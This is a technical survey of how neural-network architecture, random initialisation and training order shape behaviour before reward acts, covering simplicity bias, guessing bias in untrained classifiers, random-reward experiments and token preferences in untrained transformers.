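# Behaviours that arise from a learner's architecture and training dynamics before reward selects them

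## What counts as a behaviour that comes before reward

Machine-learning systems do many things that nobody trained them to do. Some come from how engineers designed the system, some from the random numbers it started with, and some from the order in which it learned things during training. Reward, the score developers use to encourage some behaviours over others, can act only on what the system already does. Similarly, in evolution, mutation produces variants regardless of whether they will be useful, and natural selection then sorts them. Deciding which of a system's behaviours come before reward requires a few terms and a definition that covers some awkward cases.

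A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. Training changes the weights but not the architecture, which is the number of layers, the connections between units, and the choice of activation function. The weights start at random values, called the initialisation. A single number, the random seed, determines these values and often the order of the training examples too, which complicates some of the experiments.

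Training changes the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures error on the training examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The usual method, gradient descent, computes for each weight *w* how the loss *L* would change if that weight moved slightly, then replaces *w* with *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Researchers call the path the weights take over many steps, including what the network learns first, the training dynamics.

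In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the agent never takes an action, that action can't earn a reward, so reward can't directly strengthen it.

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) gives the example of a learner who hears a blue triangle called a "blick". A learner that favours shape will take the word to mean a triangle, and one that favours colour will take it to mean a blue thing. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner favour one of the rules that fit its data.

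Selection, broadly, is any process that keeps or multiplies variants because of their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry sets out the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it in nature: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. The entry also distinguishes a "capacious" use of the word, which covers the whole cycle of variation, sorting and inheritance, from a "focused" use, which covers only the sorting. Only the focused use helps here, because nothing can come before selection if selection includes the supply of variants. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, applies something like the focused use to reinforcement learning. A computation inside the network counts as selected when it gains influence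 over the system's actions, and reward gives it that influence when the actions it promotes turn out well.

### Three meanings of "before"

In the simplest case, the behaviour exists before any training. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) passed photographs of dogs and cats through small image networks whose weights still had their random starting values. Networks that used a smooth activation function (tanh) and averaged neighbouring values mostly split the pictures about evenly between the two classes. Others used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and kept only the largest of neighbouring values. These most often put all or nearly all the pictures into one class, and the random starting weights determined which class.

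A behaviour can also arise during training on a loss that does not score it. McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained networks to turn statements such as "The zebra does chuckle" into questions such as "Does the zebra chuckle?" Two rules fit every training example: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different questions only for sentences like "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", and the training set contained no questions made from such sentences, so the loss did not score which rule a network used. Most of the trained networks still had a marked preference for one rule.

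Then there is the stretch of reinforcement learning between the agent's first action and its first reward. The agent has to do something in that time, and without a reward the starting policy determines what. Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, simulated an agent that moved through a simple space under an ordinary untrained network, with no reward function at all. Over short times it drifted in nearly straight lines, because a smooth network gives similar actions at nearby positions. The first data such an agent collects are therefore already lopsided. (Some agents also go on learning in this period from signals other than reward, and acquire skills before they ever succeed.)

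These meanings overlap, and treating them as the same causes confusion. Adamczyk's agent had neither training nor reward, whereas a language model already has settled behaviours from long training on text when it receives its first reward in reinforcement learning.

### The definition, and the trouble with prediction

A behaviour comes before reward if neither reward nor selection for that behaviour explains its presence. The definition has to be negative to cover all these cases. A behaviour can meet it even if reward later strengthens that behaviour enormously.

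*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) distinguishes selection *for* a trait, which requires that the trait cause reproductive success, from selection *of* a trait, which requires only that the trait spread as a result of selection. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises. When animals with hearts outbred animals without them, both traits spread, but there was selection for pumping alone, because the noise did not contribute to the success. Sober was answering Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who held that a mindless process cannot favour one of two traits that always occur together. He grants that the two traits will spread together, but argues that there is still a fact about which one causes the success. An experimenter can discover it by stopping one heart from pumping while it still thumps, muffling another that still pumps, and comparing how the two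 animals fare.

The definition is hard to apply to language models. A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it has never received a reward, but gradient descent has corrected it at every step. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) treats next-word prediction as a pressure that shapes a model much as an environment shapes an animal, and predicts the model's habits from it. The evidence comes from tasks in which probability should make no difference. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. If prediction is a pressure of this kind, a sceptic may say that a base model is entirely a product of selection, and that "before reward" only refers to a stage of training.

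The sceptic is right that the prediction loss explains any habit it scored directly, such as following words with other likely words. *The behavioral selection model* nonetheless puts pretraining under "implicit priors", its catch-all for influences other than selection by behaviour. That grouping is convenient for studying what reinforcement learning adds, but misleading about where the habits came from. One therefore has to name the process that a habit came before, because a habit can come before reward and still be exactly what the prediction loss selected for. Such a habit does not qualify on the strict reading of the definition, though it is still part of what reward later acts on.

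The definition still separates what the loss scores from what comes along with it. A prediction loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples. If two functions, *f* and *g*, give identical outputs on all of those examples, then *L*(*f*) = *L*(*g*). The loss may explain why the network learned one of the two, but it cannot explain why it learned *f* rather than *g*. The architecture, initial weights or path of training must explain that. Sober gives a similar example of a sieve with round holes and a batch of marbles in which all the round ones happen to be red. Only red marbles come through, but the sieve sorts them by shape. The two question rules likewise receive the same loss, so which one is learned depends on the network.

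Even the cipher result is partly a by-product. The loss scored predictions of ordinary text, in which ciphers are rare, and GPT-4's errors on them look like a well-practised habit carried over to cases the loss seldom measured. GPT-4 is also imperfect evidence of what the prediction stage produces, since developers usually train such models further afterwards, and *Embers of Autoregression* leaves that later training out of its analysis. The paper claims less than the sceptic does. It lists the training data and the architecture alongside the training task, and does not expect the task to explain every property of a language model.

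A preference for fast computation is one borderline case. *The behavioral selection model* lists it among its priors, but a reader commenting on the Alignment Forum post objects that slowness can only count against a computation if it lowers the reward, which would make the preference a result of selection. The objection is reasonable, but an architecture that made long computations hard to represent would disfavour them whatever the reward. Sober's remedy applies here too. Researchers could vary whether slowness lowers the reward and see whether the preference persists.

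### Four tests

The most direct test is to measure the system before training begins. If the behaviour is already present, training did not cause it. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Transformers Are Born Biased* and found that untrained language models strongly favour certain tokens, the units of text they predict. The test cannot show that the behaviour will last. Francazi and colleagues note that on a data set with *N* equally common classes, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − (*G* − 1/*N*), where *G* is the share of examples that the network puts into its favourite class. With two classes, a network that puts every example into the same one is right only 50% of the time, so it must lose this bias to do well. The networks they trained did lose it, but more slowly the stronger it had been. If a behaviour is absent before training, that is only weak evidence that reward produced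 it, because some behaviours can appear only after others have developed. For example, a network that cannot yet form a question cannot show a preference between two rules for forming questions.

Another test removes the reward or makes it random. Adamczyk's simulation removes it completely, which leaves no learning to observe. Experimenters with language models more often keep reinforcement learning running but assign rewards at random, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Any improvement must then come from something other than information about correctness in the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, reports that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little or got worse. *Reasoning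 or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama.

Researchers disagree about why models can improve under random or incorrect rewards. One possible explanation is memorization. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while a Llama model could reconstruct only 3.8%. The layout of the answers may also explain it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small gain on a different benchmark, LiveMathBench, where the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Other researchers suspect a detail of the training algorithm that amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

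Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran the best-controlled version of the test. They took two snapshots of one OLMo model, one saved at the end of its general training on text and the other shortly afterwards, when more task-focused material had been added to the training data. They then trained both snapshots on the same responses with the same random rewards. On responses written by the earlier snapshot, the earlier snapshot gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On responses written by the later snapshot, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7. Since the responses and rewards were the same for both, the difference must lie in the learner. These averages are safer evidence than the best single run, which went from 13.5% to 80%, because that run was the best of 16 and picking it out requires knowing the right answers.

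Training with random reward still changes a model's weights. If the model improves, it did not need information from the reward to do so, but the improvement doesn't show how much the training procedure contributed. A lack of improvement is even harder to interpret. The earliest OLMo snapshots barely improved even when Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, so seeing no improvement in those snapshots under random reward would be very weak evidence about the effect of random reward.

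Researchers can also vary the seed and hold the data fixed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. They scored between 0% and 66.2% on one kind of sentence that the training had left unsettled, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies shared their training examples and their loss, so neither can explain the spread. The seed changed both the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples, and the experiment does not show which mattered. Order alone can be enough to produce different solutions. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), every run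 of a given image model began from identical weights, yet only some runs found a general solution.

Some differences between seeds are only noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) split a test set in two and found that, after long training, seeds that scored better than others on one half were hardly more likely to do so on the other. A spread of one point may well be noise, but 66 points is far too large. Large seed effects are also not typical. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of language model and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. A behaviour common to every seed could still come from the data, the loss or the architecture, so stability does not identify its cause.

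To isolate the effect of architecture, one varies it and holds the task fixed. McCoy, Frank and Linzen did this with their question-forming networks by comparing the GRU and the LSTM, two components that engineers often treat as interchangeable. In otherwise matching networks, the GRU version moved the main verb's auxiliary 78% of the time on the deciding sentences, and the LSTM version 5%. One difference between the components is that a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1. Adding such a limit to the LSTM raised its figure to 43%, and removing the limit from the GRU lowered its figure to 54%. This is the same kind of test as Sober's muffled heart, and it is good evidence that the limit is one of the causes.

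However, a component's effect depends on the rest of the architecture. The same change to the attention mechanism, which controls how the network uses its earlier input, pushed GRU networks towards one rule and an older type of network towards the other. We also can't reliably predict a network's behaviour from its designers' intentions. A network designed to implicitly build sentence structure chose the main verb's auxiliary only 5% of the time. All these percentages are medians over 100 initialisations. Individual runs within one architecture ranged from 17% to 90%, so a comparison between two single networks would show very little.

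## What a network with random weights already computes

The question-forming experiments compared architectures after training, so they measured the combined effect of architecture and gradient descent. To see what an architecture contributes by itself, researchers can give an untrained network random weights, record the function it computes, and repeat this with new weights, often millions of times. A few functions come up repeatedly, while most never appear.

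Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, describe this in terms of a parameter-function map. The map takes a complete setting of the weights, θ, to the function *f*_θ that the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function. For example, if a network answers "yes" whenever a weighted sum of its inputs is positive, doubling every weight leaves all its answers unchanged. The probability that random weights produce a particular function *f* is

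*P*(*f*) = ∫ 1[*f*_θ = *f*] *p*(θ) dθ

Here *p*(θ) is the distribution that the random weights are drawn from, and 1[*f*_θ = *f*] equals 1 if the weights θ produce *f* and 0 if they don't. So *P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights produce *f*. If *P*(*f*) were the same for every function, the architecture would favour none of them.

### The complexity bound

Simplicity bias is the tendency to produce functions with short descriptions far more often than complex ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue for it from a result in algorithmic information theory, which studies how briefly an object can be described. The result puts a ceiling on *P*(*f*):

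*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

*K*(*f*) is, strictly, the Kolmogorov complexity of the function *f*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute that in general, so researchers estimate it, usually by writing out the network's answers to every possible input as a string of 0s and 1s and measuring how much a standard compression method, Lempel-Ziv, can shorten it. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on *f*. The first sets how quickly the upper limit on probability falls as complexity rises, and the second raises or lowers that limit for every function. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a function that takes 20 bits to describe has a probability of at most 2^−20, about one in a million, and each further bit halves the limit.

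The bound applies to maps that have a short description and send many inputs to the same output. Neural networks meet both conditions, but this does not prove that they have a simplicity bias, because a map with no bias can also satisfy the bound. For example, a map could give each of 2^128 functions the same probability, 2^−128. If no function needs more than 128 bits to describe, the ceiling with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 never drops below 2^−128, so the map satisfies the bound. The bound does imply that if a map meeting both conditions is strongly biased, the bias will favour simple functions. The rigorous version covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that is large enough. Why the bound works so well for small networks and compression-based estimates is not fully understood.

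Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether networks with random weights favour some functions over others. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one binary output. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network can express almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to 10^10 random settings of the weights and ranked the functions by how often each appeared.

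The ranking closely followed a version of Zipf's law in which the function at rank *r* has probability 1/(*r* ln *N*), with *N* = 2^128. The most common function should then appear about once in 89 draws, and the second most common half as often. The fit is impressive because the formula has no adjustable parameters. The formula's probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude across all 2^128 ranks. However, ten billion draws can't reveal much about functions with probabilities far below 10^−10, so the counts cover only about eight of those orders of magnitude and the rest is extrapolation.

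The direction of the bias does not depend on the extrapolation. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and more frequent functions also tended to be expressible by smaller logical formulas. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. In a larger test, a four-layer image network with random weights labelled 1,000 photographs, and the more probable labellings were again simpler, by a different measure of complexity.

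### A network with an exact answer

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves this bias for a very simple network, the perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each of its *n* binary inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero. The proof assumes that the perceptron adds no constant to the sum. (This constant is called a bias term, but it is unrelated to inductive bias.) The proof also assumes that the distribution of the weights stays the same when any weight changes sign, as it does if they come from a bell curve centred on zero.

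Let *t* be the number of input combinations, out of 2^*n*, for which the perceptron outputs 1. By the theorem, every value of *t* from 0 to 2^*n* − 1 has the same probability, 2^−*n*. The value 2^*n* is impossible because the all-zero input always gives a sum of zero.

The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. Take two weights of sizes 1 and 3. Three of the four input combinations give a positive sum if both weights are positive, two if only the larger is positive, one if only the smaller is positive, and none if both are negative. These four sign patterns are equally likely, so the four counts are too. Mingard and colleagues show that each sign pattern gives a different count for any number of weights of any sizes.

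With *n* = 7, there are 128 possible counts, each with probability 1/128. Only the function that outputs 0 for every input has *t* = 0, so its probability is also 1/128. We can check this directly, since a perceptron computes that function when all seven weights are negative, which happens with probability (1/2)^7. If we instead drew uniformly from all 2^128 functions of seven binary inputs, its probability would be 2^−128, smaller by a factor of more than 10^36.

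That factor overstates the bias somewhat, because a perceptron can't express most of those functions. It is fairer to compare only the functions it can express. Seven of these output 1 for exactly one input combination, and their combined probability is 1/128, an average of 1/896 each. There should be vastly more expressible functions near *t* = 64, but the combined probability at each value of *t* is still only 1/128. A function with lopsided outputs is therefore more probable on average than one with balanced outputs.

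For deeper networks, which the theorem does not cover, Mingard and colleagues proved that adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions, at least when the layers are infinitely wide. In experiments, functions with the same *t* differed in probability, and in some cases the simpler ones were clearly more likely. This bias towards simplicity was weaker with uniformly distributed weights than with weights drawn from a bell curve.

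### Why an untrained classifier favours one class

An image classifier that computes a lopsided function puts nearly every picture in the same class. Francazi and colleagues observed this in untrained networks classifying dogs and cats. They call it initial guessing bias and explain what causes it.

A network with two classes has two output units and chooses the class whose unit has the higher value. Each output is a weighted sum of values from the last hidden layer. ReLU units never produce negative numbers, so their values have positive averages across the pictures. The random output weights combine these averages into a different total for each output unit, which gives one class a head start that has nothing to do with any particular picture. How much the head start matters depends on how much the outputs vary between pictures. Francazi and colleagues express this as a ratio:

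γ = Var_W(μ) / Var_χ(*O*)

Here *O* is the value of an output unit and μ is its average over all the pictures. The numerator measures how much μ varies across random draws of the weights, and the denominator measures how much *O* varies across pictures when the weights are fixed. If γ is close to zero, the network splits the pictures about evenly between the classes. If γ is very large, one class's higher average output outweighs the differences between pictures, and the network assigns almost all of them to that class.

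The activation function can create a head start by making the hidden averages differ from zero. Tanh is symmetric around zero, so with inputs centred on zero the averages are zero and there is no head start. ReLU creates one, although shifting the function can remove most of it. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, an even split is still the most likely single outcome, but large imbalances are common. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of a group of values, pushes the averages up further and can make the most extreme splits the most likely.

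Preprocessing can also cause a guessing bias. Scaling pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, rather than centring them on zero, gives the inputs a non-zero average. Adding layers cannot create a guessing bias, but it amplifies an existing one, and in a ReLU network γ grows without limit as layers are added.

Francazi and colleagues derived these results for infinitely wide networks and random data. In their experiments with real photographs and ordinary architectures, the guessing bias was stronger than with random data, because real photographs resemble one another. The bias also appeared in a network already trained on other images and then given new, untrained final layers, so untrained layers can bias a network's guesses even when the rest of it has been trained.

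### Whether training keeps the bias

Training on balanced classes gradually removes a guessing bias, but an initial simplicity bias could survive because functions that fit the training examples equally well have the same loss.

It would certainly survive one crude form of training, which researchers call guess and check: draw random weights, discard the network if it makes any error on the training set *S*, and keep drawing until one fits. The probability of ending up with a function *f* that fits is

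*P*_B(*f*|*S*) = *P*(*f*) / *P*(*S*)

where *P*(*S*) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. (The B stands for Bayesian, since this is Bayes' rule with *P*(*f*) as the starting belief.) If one function was a thousand times more probable than another before the check and both fit, it is still a thousand times more probable afterwards. Gradient descent doesn't work this way. It follows a path through the weights, and might reach some functions much more easily than their *P*(*f*) would suggest.

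Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured how closely the two procedures agree. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, computes each training step from a small batch of examples. In their main experiment, they trained a network on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They repeated the training a million times from different random weights, stopping each run when the network first classified every training image correctly, and recorded its labels for the same 100 test images. They counted two networks as having the same function if their labels matched on all 100 images, and used the frequency of each set of labels to estimate the probability that SGD reaches that function.

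Guess and check would take far too long on this task. But very wide random networks behave like a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and one can directly sample functions from it that agree with the training data. The other estimate came from a million such samples.

About 10^30 sets of labels were possible, but the same few tens of them accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two estimates of each set's probability were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The researchers found broadly similar agreement for other architectures, data sets and versions of gradient descent, and concluded that SGD is not the main source of these networks' inductive bias. They compare the result to the evolution of RNA molecules, where a search tends to find the shapes that random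 sequences produce most often.

The agreement is striking, but the test is narrow. It distinguishes functions only by their answers on at most 100 inputs. Errors on different images were close to independent, so much of the agreement may only show that both methods misclassify the same images at similar rates. The tasks were also small, with two classes, and the networks were wide enough for the Gaussian process to approximate them well.

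There were also differences. With the Adam optimiser, a common variant of SGD, average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when the batch size went from 32 to 512, and fell back to 2.14% with a learning rate four times higher. *P*(*f*) does not depend on batch size, so this difference must have come from training. The two methods differed more when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions found by both methods then made up 99.3% of the probability under the Gaussian process but only 24.3% under gradient descent, and average errors were 5.80% and 13.4% respectively. Gradient descent found many functions that guess and check would almost never produce. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker bias among the functions that fit corrupted labels, which gives the details of the search more influence.

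### Networks with a weaker or opposite bias

None of this shows that simplicity bias causes networks to do well on new data, since some other property of the same networks might be responsible. Testing this requires changing the bias. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did so with tanh networks, whose simplicity bias weakens when the initial weights are larger. They increased the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8, trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations of seven binary inputs, and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the larger initial weights made many more errors when the target function was simple, but both sets of networks did badly when it was very complex. Larger initial weights also hurt performance on handwritten digits and small photographs.

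The tanh networks with large weights still favoured simple functions, though not enough to make them common. Each of the simplest functions was about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but the number of functions of complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*, so a random network of this kind nearly always computes a complex one. With the smaller weights, the probability of each function fell roughly as 2^−*K*, which cancels the growth in their number. Those networks produced functions of low, medium and high complexity in roughly equal proportions.

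Larger initial weights also change where gradient descent starts, so the experiment does not vary the bias alone. As a check, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions from how often random networks produce functions of each complexity and how well those functions fit the data. The predictions matched the main pattern, which suggests that the change in bias explains most of the effect.

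In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared random networks with different architectures, and their results contradict the idea that neural networks have a simplicity bias by nature. They ran each network over a grid of inputs and measured how rapidly the outputs varied across the grid and how well the outputs compressed. Nearly all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose sharply as depth or weight size increased. So although tanh avoids guessing bias when inputs are centred on zero, it can weaken simplicity bias.

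Other common components also affected complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered it, as did layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard average and spread. Multiplying internal values together raised it. The number of units in each layer had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards low frequencies, and its random functions looked like television static. It could fit training data but was practically useless on new data.

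A preference for simple functions can also be a handicap. On a task based on modular arithmetic, where the right answer changes rapidly with the inputs, ReLU networks learned the training examples perfectly but, in the harder versions, failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved every version once the researchers had tuned them towards higher complexity. In another task, both a handwritten digit and the colour of a band beside it predicted the training label. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour, while those with an intermediate bias learned the digit better. Anyone who uses simplicity to predict what an AI will learn or aim for therefore needs to consider what is simple for its architecture.

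Teney and colleagues tested whether a network learns a simple function because it starts from one. They started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones, and the trained network did not end up with a complex function. At least in that case, the bias toward simplicity came more from the functions the architecture produces across its whole range of weights than from the network's initial function.

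Teney and colleagues also suggest that ReLU and the other simplifying components became popular because researchers kept the architectures that performed well on real data. If so, simplicity bias exists before any individual network is trained, but it exists partly because engineers selected for it.

### How much gradient descent adds

Recent work has focused on the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) formulates it as the claim that, apart from the loss, the relative size of different regions of weight space is the main influence on which networks gradient descent produces. A strong version predicts that guess and check (drawing random weights until a network fits the training data) would generalise about as well as gradient descent if there were enough compute to run it.

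Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, found a case where this is false. They studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the learner represents a table of numbers as a product of several smaller or equally simple tables. They proved that, in this setting, guess and check generalises worse as the model gets wider, and gradient descent does better. Greater depth, however, improves guess and check. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites related experiments by Peleg and Hein, in which wider networks did better with SGD but not when their weights came from random sampling. Teney and colleagues' finding that width does not affect complexity is compatible with both results, because they measured random networks without requiring them to fit any data.

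The amount of training data may explain some of the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that experiments for and against the hypothesis had used data sets of different sizes. They estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy in binary networks. Gradient learning generalised better than random sampling, but its advantage usually shrank as the training set grew. Similarly, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* had earlier found that the two methods matched much more closely as the number of training images rose from 1,000 to 20,000. However, binary networks are very different from the systems that companies deploy, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) was still investigating whether an initial simplicity bias remains visible after training.

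Mingard and colleagues, who are among the strongest advocates of an inbuilt bias, use it to explain why large networks generalise at all, but leave open why some generalise much better than others. They expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the training algorithm introduces, including its ability to learn useful features of the data.

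## What an untrained language model prefers

An untrained image classifier can put nearly every photograph into one of its two classes. Some untrained language models are also biased towards certain outputs, out of tens of thousands of possible tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the model scores every token in its vocabulary on how likely it is to come next. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer.

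Each layer has two main parts. Attention takes a weighted average of vectors computed from a token and the ones before it, and adds the result to that token's vector. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes each vector separately by multiplying it by weights, applying an activation function, and multiplying by weights again. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with one vector for each token in the vocabulary and gives the highest score to the token whose vector lines up best.

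### A favourite token

Li and colleagues tested what transformers favour before training by feeding them sequences of random tokens. These sequences have no meaning, so any consistent preference must come from the architecture and the starting weights. They ran 2,000 sequences through a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. One token scored highest 58.5 times as often as chance would predict.

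Li and colleagues compared the model's most frequent token with the most frequent token in a random draw, which is a stricter test than comparing it with the average token. In a random draw of 2,000 tokens from 50,000, the average token turns up 0.04 times, but a few turn up two or three times by chance.

They then varied the architecture, seed and input length. The table gives the percentage of sequences after which the favourite token scored highest.

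| Untrained model | Seed | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | 42 | 2.60 | 4.85 | 5.20 |
| Small GPT-2 | 43 | 3.00 | 5.25 | 6.75 |
| GPT-2 with 1.2 billion weights | 42 | 3.95 | 6.20 | 6.35 |
| GPT-2 with 1.2 billion weights | 43 | 5.20 | 7.45 | 10.20 |
| Small LLaMA-2 | 42 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Small LLaMA-2 | 43 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

In the GPT-2 models, the preference grew with the length of the input and was stronger in the larger model. The preferred token depended on the seed. The larger model preferred one token under seed 42 and another under seed 43, and each preference held at all three lengths. Both seeds used the same vocabulary vectors, so the difference must come from the layers between input and output. The small GPT-2 with seed 42, however, preferred a different token at each length.

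Li and colleagues describe the preference as robust across architectures, but their results for Meta's LLaMA-2 hardly support this. The model preferred its favourite token after only six to nine of 10,000 sequences (0.06% to 0.09%), and chance alone would give the most frequent token four or five. The excess is statistically significant by their test, but it is tiny, and the favourite changed whenever the sequence length did. The extreme preference may therefore be largely a feature of GPT-2 and similar designs.

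### How different inputs end up alike

An untrained model will keep preferring the same token if different inputs produce final vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity, which measures this, is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Unrelated random vectors with hundreds of entries nearly always score close to 0. In the small GPT-2, the final vectors for different random inputs had an average similarity of 0.46. Li and colleagues also averaged these vectors in each of 100 untrained models. In 76% of the models, the token that best matched the average was the model's preferred token.

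To find the cause, they built versions of the network with one part missing. With attention alone, the average similarity was about 0.0001, and the network had no favourite token. With MLPs alone, it was 0.25, and clear favourites appeared. So the MLPs start the effect, and attention strengthens it.

The MLPs do this because their activation function treats positive and negative numbers differently. Suppose that two unrelated inputs give a ReLU unit the values *u*₁ and *u*₂, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². With negative values set to zero, the unit's average output is σ/√(2π). The average product of its two outputs is the square of that, σ²/(2π), while the average square of one output is σ²/2. Across many units, the cosine similarity is the ratio of these two numbers:

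[σ²/(2π)] / [σ²/2] = 1/π ≈ 0.32

The next random weights barely change the angle between the vectors if the layer is wide. Two unrelated inputs therefore have an expected similarity of 1/π after one simplified layer. A second layer raises it to about 0.49, and each further layer brings it closer to 1. With a symmetric activation function such as tanh, the similarity stays at 0. The activation function's asymmetry also gives untrained image classifiers their guessing bias.

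GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is almost a straight line near zero, so its asymmetry only matters for large enough inputs. Layer normalisation makes the inputs large enough by raising their standard deviation from 0.011 to about 0.55.

Attention then averages the vectors of many tokens. After the first MLP, each vector has a part that it shares with all the others and a part of its own. Averaging keeps the shared part, while the individual parts mostly cancel out. If attention weighs *T* tokens equally, the similarity between the averages of two unrelated sequences is

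(1/π) / [1/π + (1 − 1/π)/*T*] = *T* / (*T* + π − 1)

For 128 tokens this similarity is 0.98, compared with 0.49 for a second MLP layer. The formula also suggests that longer inputs gave stronger favourites because averaging over more tokens removes more of the differences between inputs. A full transformer has a lower similarity because its residual connections carry each token's earlier vector forward alongside the average.

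This mechanism may also explain why the small LLaMA-2 had almost no favourite, a question Li and colleagues do not address. LLaMA-2's MLP multiplies the output of its asymmetric function by a second weighted sum. At initialisation, that sum is positive about as often as negative, so the products should average close to zero and the outputs for different inputs should have little in common. The two models also differ in other ways, such as their normalisation, so one would have to change the activation function alone to confirm this.

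### Whether the seed stays visible

Training has to remove a strong preference, just as it has to remove a guessing bias, so Li and colleagues looked for traces of the starting weights in the final hidden layer, one step before the predictions. They picked the 50 entries of the final vector with the highest averages in an untrained model, and measured how well each entry's values across random inputs correlated before and after training. The correlations were small and overlapped with those for a model trained from a different seed, but they were higher on average.

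Their identification method, SeedPrint, pools many such weak correlations. It selects the vector entries with high averages in both models it compares, computes a rank correlation for each entry, and tests whether these correlations are higher than two unrelated models would produce. They used it on four small LLaMA-style models that were trained on the same 10 billion or so tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. SeedPrint matched each one to its own untrained version, with *p*-values from about 0.003 down to 10^−9 in one version of the test. When they paired trained models with the wrong starting weights, no *p*-value fell below the 0.01 threshold. Similar experiments with Qwen-style models gave the same result.

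SeedPrint also linked Meta's Llama-2-7B to CodeLlama-7B, a version of it trained on a further 500 billion tokens. This is weaker evidence about starting weights, because the match could come from what Llama-2-7B had already learned in its main training.

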